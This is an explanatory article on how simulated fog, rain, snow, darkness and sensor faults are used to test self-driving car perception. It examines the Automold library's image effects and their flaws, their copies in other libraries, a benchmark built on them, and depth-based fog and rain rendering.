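# Simulated weather, night and sensor degradation in tests of autonomous driving perception

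## How weather, darkness and faulty sensors affect a self-driving car's perception

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras, usually along with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. *Perception* is the part of the driving system that uses this data to identify vehicles, pedestrians, lane lines and free road. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network computes a steering angle directly from the camera image. Fog, rain, snow, darkness and dirty or damaged sensors all degrade the sensor data, and developers need to know how much degradation a system can tolerate. Many test this by simulating these conditions, for instance by adding fog to a photograph taken on a clear day or by driving a virtual car through virtual rain.

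Researchers simulate bad weather because dangerous weather is rare and never repeats itself exactly. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) point out in *FogDrive* that real fog varies in density, comes mixed with changes in light and traffic, and usually leaves no clear image of the same scene for comparison. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can schedule rain or repeat it with the same intensity, spread across the road and traffic. Weather halls partly solve this problem. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded a test car with radar, lidar and camera in rain and fog that they could set and repeat, by day and by night. But such halls are small, and some events are too rare to plan around. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) gives the example of a once-in-a-century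 snowfall in New Orleans, the kind of event for which the robotaxi company prepares its cars in simulation.

Driving more does not solve the problem either. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) cites an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. Only a small part of those kilometres would be driven in fog, and a software update can then require new evidence.

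In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA was investigating nine crashes in which a Tesla was running the company's "Full Self-Driving" software in visibility reduced by causes such as glare, fog or airborne dust (NHTSA, 2026). It had opened the case in October 2024 over four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The alleged defect is that the software may fail to detect that its view has degraded and to warn the driver, who remains responsible. The crash rate can't be calculated from these counts without the distance driven in such conditions.

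### What each condition does to a camera

Water droplets in fog scatter light. Some of the light from a car ahead never reaches the camera lens, and daylight from other directions takes its place, so the car fades towards the grey of the fog. Objects fade more with distance, so a van ten metres away may keep its colours while a pedestrian eighty metres away is invisible. Engineers describe fog by its visibility distance, which Panwar and colleagues define as the range at which an object's contrast drops to 5 per cent of its clear-air value. The densest fog in their dataset has a visibility of about 50 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in under four seconds.

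Falling rain draws streaks across the camera image, and each streak is gone by the next frame. A drop on the lens distorts or blocks the same part of the view in every frame until it is wiped off. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) warn in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* that a single drop can disable a camera of any resolution. Spray from other vehicles hides them and whatever is behind them. Wet roads reflect headlights and traffic lights, so each light appears twice, and the reflections can obscure the lane markings.

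Snow obscures a camera's view and also changes the road scene itself. Flakes in the air blur the edges of objects, and flakes on the lens melt into slush that can refreeze into an opaque crust. On the ground, snow buries lane lines and kerbs, and ploughs pile it into banks that narrow the road. Waymo treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, on roads that may be ploughed, slushy, icy or marked only by tyre tracks. Adding white specks to a summer photograph simulates the falling flakes but leaves the lane lines visible.

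At night the camera receives little light, so random sensor noise makes up a larger share of the signal. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise, and keeping the shutter open longer blurs anything that moves. Oncoming headlights wash out the pixels around them. Low sun does the same by day, and Zhang and colleagues note that very strong light can cut a camera's visibility almost to zero. Turning down the brightness of a daytime image doesn't reproduce the night effects, because the shadows still come from the sun, the noise is low and the street lamps are off.

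Sensor faults can look like weather, or like each other. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image damage by whether it arises in the environment, in the sensor and its optics, in image-processing software, or in data transfer. For example, an out-of-focus lens blurs objects according to their distance, a long exposure blurs them according to their motion, and excessive smoothing by software blurs the whole image about equally. The origin matters because a detector that copes with one kind of blur may still fail on another, even where a person could hardly tell the pictures apart. Stones also crack lens covers, and road dirt builds up on them.

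### Lidar and radar in the same conditions

Lidar maps its surroundings as a set of 3D points, called a point cloud. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Fog impairs it badly, because droplets reflect part of each pulse back early and weaken the echo from objects behind them. Zhang and colleagues describe fog-chamber recordings with a visibility of 17 metres, in which lidar registered a person only from 13 metres away, and with very few points. Ordinary rain in the air weakens the beam only slightly, but drops on the sensor's window can take a quarter to a half of its power. Snow swirling behind the car ahead can leave holes in the point cloud. In one set of tests, an even layer of dust on the scanner cut its maximum range by 75 per cent.

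Radar holds up best in bad weather because its waves are long. Panwar and colleagues give a wavelength of about 4 millimetres for a typical automotive radar, compared with 1 to 40 micrometres for the size of fog droplets. Radar waves pass such small droplets almost undisturbed, whereas lidar's much shorter waves scatter strongly. Heavy rain does weaken radar. Zhang and colleagues put the loss at roughly 10 decibels per kilometre in rain of 25 millimetres an hour, compared with about 35 for lidar in similar visibility. Over 100 metres, radar would therefore lose about a fifth of its power and lidar more than half. But according to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), radar provides only coarse geometry, which makes it poor at telling a pedestrian from a post.

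Zhang and colleagues also rated how much each condition affects each sensor, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or outright failure). A rating of 3 means perception errors up to 30 per cent of the time.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (under 4 mm/h) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm/h) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dense smoke or mist (visibility under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
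| Snow | 2 falling, 3 lying | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt on the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These grades are rough because they come from a survey of many dissimilar experiments. The low grades for cameras in snow also seem inconsistent with the survey's own account of snow burying lane lines. The ordering of the sensors in rain and fog is more reliable because it follows from the physics.

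Simulated tests rely on assumptions about how weather affects each sensor. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data in their foggy scenes unchanged and found that adding radar improved detection at every fog density. Their reason for leaving the data unchanged is sound, but the size of the improvement depends partly on that choice.

### The terms that testers use

A perception model learns from recordings made mostly in fair weather. When the car drives through sleet, its sensor data no longer resembles the training data. Researchers call this difference a *distribution shift*. Data from a dry street like those in the training set is *in-distribution*, while data from the same street in sleet is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

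*Augmentation* means altering an existing image or point cloud to make a new one, such as drawing rain streaks over a photograph of a dry motorway. A fixed procedure for degrading data in this way is called a *corruption* or *perturbation*, and its strength setting is the *severity*, usually a number from 1 to 5. Severity has no physical unit, so "fog, severity 3" does not correspond to a particular visibility in metres. The numbers also do not carry over from one program to another. Becker and colleagues compared two implementations of "Gaussian blur", each with levels 1 to 5, and found that the levels did not match.

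In *open-loop* testing, the model runs on a fixed recording. A steering network may output a sharp left turn in fog, but the next frame shows the road from the human driver's path. In *closed-loop* testing, the output steers the car, so a small error in one frame shifts the camera for the next, and the errors can add up until the car leaves its lane. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different inputs caused failures under the two methods.

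A driving system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, including weather, in which it is meant to work. Zhang and colleagues describe a University of Michigan shuttle that stopped running whenever its windscreen wipers had to work continuously. Operators also suspend service when bad weather is forecast. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo halted its cars there in November 2026 ahead of storms and possible flooding. This precaution does not imply that the cars' perception failed.

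The *reality gap* is the difference between the result of a simulated test and the result the matching real test would give. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it misleads. If simulated rain never puts a drop on the lens, a weak system may pass, which creates false confidence. If simulated fog hides even the car directly in front, a sound system may fail, and engineers then spend time on a false alarm.

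### Training, comparing and estimating safety

How much the reality gap matters depends on what the synthetic weather is for. Weather used for training does not have to be realistic. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) examines data efficiency by training detectors on synthetic fog and then adapting them to real data. Such training succeeds if the detectors score better on real foggy images, even if the synthetic fog is crude.

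To be useful for comparing models, synthetic fog must rank them in the same order as real fog, even if the scores themselves are wrong. Panwar and colleagues compared detectors trained directly on foggy data with detectors that received images cleaned by dehazing software, and the detectors trained on foggy data did better. They also found that two standard measures of how closely a cleaned image resembles the clear original poorly predicted how much the cleaning helped detection. A plausible measure can therefore rank methods in the wrong order, so rankings from synthetic fog need to be checked against real fog.

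An estimate of safety requires the failure rate under each condition, the frequency of that condition on the roads in question, and a link between the simulator's settings and physical quantities. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distance at which its system detects objects in fog, smoke and glare, together with parameters such as visibility range or fog density. A score at severity 3 does not provide these values. Robustness to simulated disturbances also does not by itself establish that a test corresponds to reality, as Lambertenghi and colleagues stress. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the gap between simulation and reality, only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes.

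### Four ways to make a condition

The simplest method edits the pixels of a clear image by brightening, darkening, blurring or adding streaks to it, without using any information about what the image shows. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, describes the usual result, in which the added rain has no physical connection to the shape or lighting of the scene and often leaves conspicuous streaks and shifts in colour. A detector may then fail because of these artefacts rather than the effects of real rain.

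Computing the effect from depth requires the distance to every point in the image. A program can then correctly make fog look thicker farther away and weaken lidar echoes by a matching rule. The original lighting doesn't change, so a sunny street still has hard shadows after fog is added.

A simulator such as CARLA, an open-source virtual world for driving research, renders the whole scene in three dimensions. Wet roads can reflect headlights, and the car can drive in closed loop, which is impossible with a fixed set of photographs. But the streets, vehicles and pedestrians are artificial, so a model trained on real images faces a distribution shift even in clear virtual weather. The methods can also be combined. Panwar and colleagues rendered clear scenes in CARLA, then added fog computed from depth.

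Generative models learn what bad weather looks like from examples. *RealWeather* (2026) uses real bad-weather video. Because no matching clear video exists, it first creates an artificial clear version of each clip, then trains the model to turn that version back into the real one. Such a model can produce effects that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may also move or erase a pedestrian, so the labels from the original footage no longer fit. *AutoAWG* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tension between visual quality and reusable labels, and constrains its generator to preserve safety-critical objects. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) ties the generator to an explicit description of the scene's geometry and lighting, but still lists the splash from passing vehicles among the effects it struggles to reproduce.

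## Automold: weather effects added to single images

Automold is an open-source Python library that alters the pixels of a road photograph to make it look snowy, rainy, foggy or dark. Ujjwal Saxena built it on OpenCV, a standard image-processing toolkit, and released it in 2018 for use in training neural networks. In an article on the programming site freeCodeCamp, Saxena compares a neural network to a driver who has only known sunshine and is confused by the first rain, and proposes adding rain to existing photographs so that the network can be trained on it before driving in it. Saxena's GitHub profile lists Automold alongside several projects from Udacity's self-driving course. The library has more than 600 stars on GitHub and more than 100 forks, which are copies made by other developers.

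The article prints code for each effect, and the library's functions follow the same ideas with different settings. Metric3D, a project that estimates depth from single photographs, includes a copy of these functions in its training code under the name *weather aug utils*. Besides weather, the library can add gravel, sun flare, motion blur and autumn leaves.

### Brightness, shadow and night

A digital photograph stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 255. For most effects, Automold converts these into the HLS colour space, which consists of hue (which colour), lightness and saturation (how vivid the colour is). Lightness is the average of the largest and smallest of the red, green and blue amounts. Black has a lightness of 0, white 255, and a mid-grey (100, 100, 100) has a lightness of 100. Pure red (255, 0, 0) has a lightness of only about 128.

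Saxena's code changes the brightness by multiplying the lightness of every pixel by the same random number between 0.5 and 1.5, capping the result at 255. The library allows a wider range, with a "brighten" function that multiplies lightness by up to 2 and a "darken" function that multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. To add a shadow, the code halves the lightness inside a random polygon. The shadow has a hard edge and doesn't correspond to any object in the scene.

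Multiplying lightness is a poor way to darken colours that are almost white. A sunlit lane line, for example, might be a slightly warm white with RGB values of 255, 250, 240. HLS treats this colour as fully saturated, although it looks almost colourless. Halving its lightness while leaving the saturation alone gives about 247, 165, 0, a vivid orange. Halving all three RGB values instead would give a dull grey-white. Albumentations, a widely used augmentation library that adapted the shadow function, darkens the three colours directly. According to a comment in its code, shading through the lightness channel creates artefacts.

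Automold has no separate night effect, so users darken a daytime picture. A guide to the library on Tencent Cloud presents the brightness control as a way to get overcast skies and dusk. With a multiplier of 0.2, grey asphalt falls from a pixel value of 100 to 20 and a bright sky from 220 to 44. A headlight falls from 255 to 51, but in a real night photograph it would stay at 255 and brighten the pixels around it. Sensor noise shrinks by the same factor, so the picture is cleaner than the original. Apart from rounding and the colour errors, a network could undo the darkening by multiplying by 5.

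### Snow

Saxena's snow function changes only pixels with a lightness below 140, multiplying that lightness by 2.5 and capping the result at 255. Saxena reasons that the dark parts of a landscape photograph are mostly roads, trees and hills, which snow would cover.

Around the threshold of 140, the darker of two nearly identical greys can end up much brighter, because a pixel at 139 becomes 255 while one at 141 stays at 141. Camera noise alone can put neighbouring pixels of the same asphalt on either side of the threshold, and an even road surface then breaks up into white and grey specks.

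The effect on a lane line depends on how bright the road was in the clear photograph. A line with a lightness of 200 stays visible on asphalt at 60, which rises to 150, though with much less contrast. It vanishes on asphalt at 80, which rises to exactly 200. On asphalt at 110, the road turns pure white and the line becomes darker than its surroundings. Real snow can bury a white line but doesn't turn it dark, so a steering network that fails on the third image may be failing because of this reversal of contrast.

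The rule also turns pure red, pure green and pure yellow white, because it raises their lightness to 255, and a pixel with that lightness is white whatever its hue. A slightly paler red (255, 60, 40) has a lightness just under 148, so the rule leaves it unchanged. Whether a traffic light keeps its colour under this snow can therefore depend on the camera's exposure.

In the library, the user sets a snow coefficient between 0 and 1, which the code converts to a threshold between 85 and 212.5. The article's threshold of 140 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.43. The multiplier remains 2.5, so a higher coefficient whitens more pixels, each by the same factor.

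| Original lightness | Article (threshold 140) | Library, coefficient 0 (threshold 85) | Library, coefficient 1 (threshold 212.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 84 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 100 | 250 | 100 | 250 |
| 139 | 255 | 139 | 255 |
| 141 | 141 | 141 | 255 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 255 |
| 230 | 230 | 230 | 230 |

A coefficient of 0 should mean no snow, but it still turns a dark grey of 84 into a light grey of 210, as the second row shows. A plot of a detector's score against this coefficient therefore starts with an already distorted image.

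The snow effect selects pixels by lightness alone, so tree trunks and the undersides of cars whiten as readily as the road. It adds no falling flakes and no layer of snow on the ground. Kerbs keep their height, and there are no banks or tyre tracks. Saxena concedes that the effect is not a complete alternative to snowy roads and that it works badly on dark pictures, where a pixel with a lightness of 20 reaches only 50.

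### Rain

The rain function draws 1,500 short lines at random positions, each 20 pixels long, 2 pixels wide and light grey, all with the same random slant. It then blurs the whole picture by replacing each pixel with the average of the 7 by 7 square around it. Finally, it multiplies the picture's lightness by 0.7, since rainy days are usually dull.

The blur probably does more harm than the rain lines. If a vertical streak 2 pixels wide has a value of 200 on a background of 100, it fills only two of the seven columns in each square that the blur averages, so its value drops to about 129. The darkening then lowers the streak to 90 and the background to 70, which leaves a difference of 20 instead of 100, and the streak is now 8 pixels wide. A distant lane line of the same width and brightness is changed in the same way and ends up looking like a raindrop. When a lane detector fails on such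 a picture, the same photograph with only the blur applied would be a useful control.

Because the article sets everything in pixels, the same settings produce heavier rain in smaller images. If no two lines overlapped, 1,500 lines of 20 by 2 pixels would cover 60,000 pixels, which is 6.5 per cent of a 1280 by 720 image but 26 per cent of a 640 by 360 one. The blur also reaches twice as far across the scene in the smaller image. A laboratory that shrinks its images before adding rain will therefore run a harder test than one that adds rain first with the same settings.

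The library partly corrects this. It draws one streak for every 600 pixels of image area and makes each streak 1 pixel wide, so the streaks cover about 3.3 per cent of the picture at any resolution. By the same calculation, its three named kinds of rain, "drizzle", "heavy" and "torrential", cover 1.3, 5 and 12 per cent, but the names aren't tied to rainfall rates in millimetres per hour. All three share the 7 by 7 blur and the 0.7 darkening, so drizzle blurs a distant pedestrian as much as torrential rain does. Streak length is still set in pixels, so a default streak spans nearly 3 per cent of the height of an image 720 pixels high and almost 6 per cent of one 360 pixels high.

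The library also contains what looks like a bug. When the user sets no slant, the code picks a random one and uses it to choose where the streaks start, but then draws them with the default value of -1, so every streak leans one pixel to the left. The excerpts on Tencent Cloud contain the same lines, so the bug isn't unique to Metric3D's copy. Training pictures made with the default settings show almost vertical rain, although the article describes a random slant. Users who set the slant themselves get the slant they chose.

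The rain effect does not include spray, drops on the lens or reflections on wet asphalt. For heavier rain, Saxena runs the fog and rain functions one after the other, reasoning that there is always some haze in a downpour.

### Fog

Saxena calls fog the hardest effect to code. The version in the article first multiplies the lightness of every pixel by 0.8. Then it picks thousands of squares, 100 pixels on a side, adds 1 to the lightness inside each and blurs that lightness slightly. The squares start at the centre of the picture and spread outwards in stages, so they overlap most at the centre. Saxena wanted the fog thickest at the far end of the road, which appears at the centre when the road is straight and level.

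For an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, the code draws 2,500 squares. On average, about 66 of them cover a pixel at the centre, and about 10 cover a pixel a tenth of the way in from the left edge. Asphalt with a lightness of 100 therefore ends up near 146 in the middle and near 90 at the side, where the simulated fog darkens it. The blur acts on lightness alone, so a red car loses its shading but keeps a crisp red outline, whereas real fog would fade its colour.

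The library replaces the squares with translucent white circles and scales them to the image. At full strength on the same image size, it draws 42 circles with a radius of 213 pixels, each mixing in 8 per cent white. About 11 circles overlap at the centre, leaving roughly 40 per cent of the original colour there, while a pixel in a top corner usually lies under one circle or none. The code also blurs the picture with a window that grows with the fog setting, up to 42 by 42 pixels.

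Neither version accounts for distance. A lorry ten metres ahead, in the middle of the frame, disappears into the haze, while a hill a kilometre off to the side stays clear. On a bend, the far end of the road lies outside the thickest fog. Objects therefore vanish in the wrong order. This matters particularly in safety tests, because a braking system needs to detect the nearest obstacle and this fog may hide that obstacle first.

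### Several frames in a row

Saxena wrote these effects for single photographs, but the library's functions also accept a list of images, so a user with a video will naturally pass in its frames. The functions differ in how they handle such a list.

| Effect | What changes from one frame to the next |
|---|---|
| Brightening or darkening | The strength, at random, unless the user fixes it |
| Shadow | The polygons, at random |
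| Snow | Nothing: one threshold for all frames |
| Rain | Nothing: the same lines at the same pixels |
| Fog | The circles, at random, and also the density unless the user fixes it |
| Sun flare | The position, at random, unless the user fixes it |

Rain drawn at the same pixels in every frame looks like scratches on the lens, because the lines stay still while the road moves behind them. A model that compares successive frames can learn to subtract this fixed pattern, which it could not do with real rain. A tracker may treat the lines as an object attached to the bonnet.

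If the user instead calls the function separately for each frame, the code draws a new set of lines every time. This is more realistic for drops near the camera, whose streaks are gone by the next frame. Drops farther away take several frames to cross the picture, so in a real video they move down it, while the redrawn ones appear for one frame and vanish. With the article's code, the slant also changes on every call, so the wind seems to swing from left to right many times a second. Automold has no speed setting, unlike *gen rain*, a script that makes small background videos of rain and lets the user set speed, slant, length and width.

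The simulated fog flickers even more, because the library picks a random density coefficient between 0.3 and 1 for every frame unless the user fixes it. By the arithmetic used above, the white veil over the centre of a 1280 by 720 image can jump from about 10 per cent to about 60 per cent from one frame to the next. Fixing the density removes most of that jump, but the circles still move at random. Real fog changes over seconds, and a car ahead fades or sharpens steadily with its distance. A monitor that detects sudden changes in the video would raise an alarm at this flicker even if it could not recognise fog.

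Snow flickers from frame to frame even when the threshold is fixed. If noise or a small change in exposure moves the lightness of asphalt back and forth across the threshold, for example between 139 and 141, the asphalt will switch between white and grey. The threshold also causes an abrupt change when a tester raises the coefficient slowly to imitate worsening weather. A road surface with a lightness of 100 stays at 100 until the coefficient passes 0.12, then jumps to 250 in a single frame. The CODiT experiments use Automold to turn clear drives gradually to rain, fog, snow or night.

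### The recipes in other libraries

Most people can use Automold's effects without installing it. The library imgaug has a transform named FastSnowyLandscape, whose documentation links to Saxena's article and first shows an example with a threshold of 140 and a multiplier of 2.5. By default, the transform picks a random threshold between 100 and 255 and a random multiplier between 1 and 4, which varies the images but still reverses their tones. imgaug makes fog from cloud-like random noise and adds falling snowflakes as a separate effect. Resolution is a problem here too, since the manual's examples use different flake sizes and speeds for small, medium and large images.

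Albumentations took over more of Automold. In the source code of an older release, the snow, rain and shadow functions all cite Automold's repository, while the fog function cites nothing. *icevision RandomRain*, a page in the manual for Abdullayev's R interface to the fastai library, repeats the credit for rain. In the current online documentation of Albumentations, only "bleach", one of two snow methods, still credits Automold. The rain entry refers to other sources, but its defaults are still the light grey of 200, the 7-pixel blur and the 0.7 darkening. The fog entry cites two Wikipedia articles, but its circle transparency of 0.08 and density range of 0.3 to 1 exactly match Automold's, so the fog very probably comes from Automold too.

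Rain streaks in Albumentations now default to an eighth of the image height, so they scale with resolution. A newer fog effect makes haze thicker with distance, but it estimates distance from a pixel's position in the image. By default, it treats the top of the frame as far away and the bottom as near, so the roof of a lorry just ahead gets more fog than its bumper. The documentation wrongly describes the bleach method as brightening pixels above the threshold. The older code brightens those below it, as Saxena's does.

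Kornia, a library for processing images in neural-network training, contains the same snow rule without crediting its source. By default, it doubles the lightness of every pixel in the darker half of the scale. In Kornia, a coefficient of 0 leaves the image unchanged, and an option applies the same setting to every image in a batch.

A paper that adds snow with Albumentations, imgaug or Kornia may be using a rule that Saxena wrote for training images. If two studies use different libraries and get similar results, the shared rule may be the reason. To check whether they used the same rule, a reader needs the function's name and settings as well as the library's name.

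### Adding what the recipes leave out

Editing pixels takes little computation and moves nothing in the scene, so the boxes that mark cars and pedestrians in the original image still fit. Each edited image can also be compared with its clear original. But rule-based libraries such as imgaug and Albumentations can't reproduce reflections on wet surfaces, plausible build-up of snow or realistic scattering in fog, according to *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), which also compares their realism with that of generative models.

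Some researchers have added further layers of effects by hand. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) applies effects built on Albumentations and Kornia to the clear-weather images in ACDC, a dataset that pairs them with real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. Its rain recipe removes 60 per cent of the colour, shifts the rest towards blue and darkens the picture. It then adds up to three groups of 100 to 500 streaks, followed by drops on the windscreen and two kinds of blur. Part of the darkening comes from a gamma correction of 1.5, which lowers dark tones proportionally more than bright ones. A mid-grey of 128 falls to about 91, but a lamp at 240 falls only to about 233. Automold's flat multiplier would dim both by the same proportion.

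*A-BDD* (2024) separates rain into parts. Its 1,820 base images come in versions with only road reflections, only drops on the lens or only streaks, and in combinations of these with an overcast sky and fog. A tester can therefore find out which part of "rain" makes a detector fail, which isn't possible with Automold's single rain function. The strengths of each part were still chosen by trying settings and checking a small sample of the results, so a level of 3 has no more physical meaning here than elsewhere.

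Judging these effects by eye has limits. *Worsening Perception* (2021), a study of autonomous racing cars, used the fog effect from Albumentations to simulate drops of water on the lens. It removed the effect's blur and kept the translucent blobs, whose size, transparency and randomness looked right for drops. The blobs may well be a reasonable imitation of a wet lens, but that resemblance suggests they were never a close imitation of fog.

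Visual inspection can at least catch gross errors. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), which tests driver-assistance systems with 38 static image changes, including snow and fog, inspected each kind of change and excluded from its default set those that distorted the scene unrealistically, for instance by removing the road. Automold's snow would need this check for every image, since the same setting can leave a lane line visible in one photograph and erase it in the next.

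### A benchmark that darkens pictures with Automold

Automold is still used in tests. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for driving systems built on vision-language models, which take in both images and text. In this open-loop test, the systems receive altered recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and predict the car's path over the next three seconds. Liao and colleagues used Automold only for darkness and excessive brightness, and took snow, rain, fog and motion blur from imgaug.

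The three brightness levels are listed as 1, 3 and 5. Automold's brighten function rejects any coefficient above 1, so 3 and 5 must stand for other values, which the description of the settings doesn't give. The darkness levels are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Automold subtracts the darkness coefficient from 1, so these levels would leave 80, 40 and 20 per cent of the original lightness.

The two milder levels of darkness had almost no effect on the benchmark's own model, which uses cameras, lidar and radar. Its average path error was 0.39 metres on clear recordings and 0.39 and 0.40 metres at these two levels. At the hardest level, the error rose to 0.91 metres and the rate of predicted collisions rose from 0.14 to 0.46 per cent. The hardest fog, rain and snow gave errors of only 0.42 to 0.44 metres, although Liao and colleagues had also degraded the lidar data in those conditions but not in the dark.

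The levels of different effects have no common scale, and the ranking changes with the model, so these results don't establish that night is more dangerous for this model than fog. UniAD, an older driving system without a language component, had an average error of 0.84 metres in the dark and 1.05 metres in snow. The dark images are daylight scenes at a fifth of their lightness, with dim headlamps, little noise and, in places, false colours caused by the scaling. A model could fail on them because it has never seen such underexposed images, yet still manage on a lit street at night. It could also cope with them but fail when oncoming headlights dazzle the camera.

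## Fog and rain computed from scene depth

A short formula can use the scene's distance from the camera at each pixel to replace Automold's fog patches with fog that thickens with distance. Rain takes more work because nearby drops appear as separate streaks, but simulating it starts from the same distance map. Researchers developed both methods between 2017 and 2020, and the newest simulators still build on them.

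### The fog equation

The standard model of daytime fog, known as Koschmieder's law, mixes two colours at every pixel:

observed colour = t × clear colour + (1 − t) × airlight

*Airlight* is the daylight that fog droplets scatter towards the camera, and so the colour of the fog itself. The *transmission* t is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. It shrinks with the distance d:

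t = exp(−βd)

The *attenuation coefficient* β sets the density of the fog. At β = 0.02 per metre, the fog removes about 2 per cent of the remaining light in every metre. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is about 3/β, or 150 metres here. Meteorologists call it fog only when visibility is below 1 kilometre, so β is at least 0.003 per metre.

The table applies the equation to a dark car with a pixel value of 60 on asphalt with a value of 100, using β = 0.02 and an airlight of 200.

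| Distance | t | Car | Asphalt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 1 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 10 m | 0.82 | 85 | 118 | 33 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 148 | 163 | 15 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 193 | 195 | 2 |

A method that ignores depth might mix 18 per cent fog colour into every pixel. The car would then have a pixel value of 85 at any distance, and a detector that found it at 10 metres would have nearly the same contrast available at 150 metres.

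Guessing the depth can be worse than ignoring it. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) uses the fog equation but sets each pixel's distance by its image row, from 160 metres at the top to zero at the bottom. If a pedestrian stands 10 metres away with their head in the middle of the frame, the head is treated as 80 metres away. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, it should keep 74 per cent of its colour but keeps only 9 per cent. The paper also gives β as 0.0375, which corresponds to a visibility of 80 metres, although its own formula yields 0.030 for 100 metres.

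### Foggy Cityscapes

In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) added fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from German cities. Two side-by-side cameras photographed each scene. Distant objects shift less between the left and right images than near ones, so a program can calculate depth from the size of the shift. The resulting depth maps had large holes and gross errors.

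To repair a depth map, the program discards the depth wherever the two matched pixels differ clearly in colour. It then divides the photograph into about 2,000 small patches and treats each as flat. If at least 60 per cent of a patch has valid depth, the program fits a plane to it. Otherwise, it uses the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. A final filter smooths the transmission while preserving the edges in the photograph.

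Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions of the dataset, with β from 0.005 to 0.06 and visibility from about 600 down to 50 metres. The fog looked unconvincing in sunny photographs, so they kept only overcast scenes in which the program had taken the airlight from actual sky. This left 550 of the 3,475 carefully labelled images. They also added fog to 20,000 more images without filtering them this way.

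They tested the benefit on 101 real photographs of foggy roads, about half taken with a phone around Zurich and half from the web. The task was semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area they cover together, then averages the results over all classes.

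Further training on 498 synthetic images raised one network's score from 34.9 to 37.8 per cent. With a cruder repair of the depth maps, the score reached only 36.2, so accurate depth accounted for about half of the gain. The score of a stronger network, RefineNet, rose from 44.3 to 46.3 per cent, and to 49.7 with the 20,000 extra images included. Some of that last increase may come from the greater variety of streets. In a separate test on 33 of the photographs, average precision, a detection score lowered by missed objects and false alarms, rose from 30.5 to 35.3 per cent for cars but stayed at 10.3 for people.

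Training on thicker synthetic fog, with a visibility of 150 metres, gave a score of 36.1 per cent, compared with 37.8 at 300 metres. Sakaridis and colleagues inferred from this that the real photographs mostly show light or medium fog. Without measured visibility for those photographs, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether a network fails at the same visibility in synthetic and real fog. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 25,000 computer-generated foggy scenes instead of photographs. This gave better results on real fog than earlier methods, and adding the earlier data improved them further.

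### Rain from a rainfall rate

The renderer in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) lets the user set rainfall in millimetres per hour. Moderate rain is around 10 and heavy rain above 50. Outside the tropics, rates of 200 usually last only a few minutes.

The rainfall rate, R, determines how many drops of each size are in the air. *Learning from Rendering* (2025) gives a common formula, in which the number of drops with a diameter of D millimetres is proportional to exp(−4.1 R^−0.21 D). When R rises from 5 to 50, the number of 1-millimetre drops triples, while the number of 3-millimetre drops grows about 29-fold. Larger drops also fall faster. According to a curve that *GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) fitted to measurements, a 1-millimetre drop falls at 3.4 metres per second and a 3-millimetre drop at 7.4.

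The length of a rain streak is the drop's speed multiplied by the camera's exposure time. Halder and colleagues used an exposure time of 2 milliseconds for KITTI, a German driving dataset, so a 1-millimetre drop leaves a streak about 7 millimetres long. Their simulator adds the car's motion, which slants and lengthens the streaks.

Very few drops are close enough to the camera to form a visible streak. With KITTI's camera, only 1.24 per cent of the drops in rain of 50 mm/h cover a pixel or more. The program renders the rest as a thin veil, using a version of the fog equation with β = 0.312 R^0.67 per kilometre. At 50 mm/h, visibility is about 700 metres, so the veil is thinner than the lightest fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

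A nearby drop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens, so its brightness depends on surroundings that the photograph doesn't show. The program estimates those surroundings from the photograph and chooses a streak from a database of 20, each in ten variants because drops wobble as they fall. It fits the streak to the drop's path, blurs it to match the camera's focus and blends it into the photograph. Unlike Automold, it then restores the picture's average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

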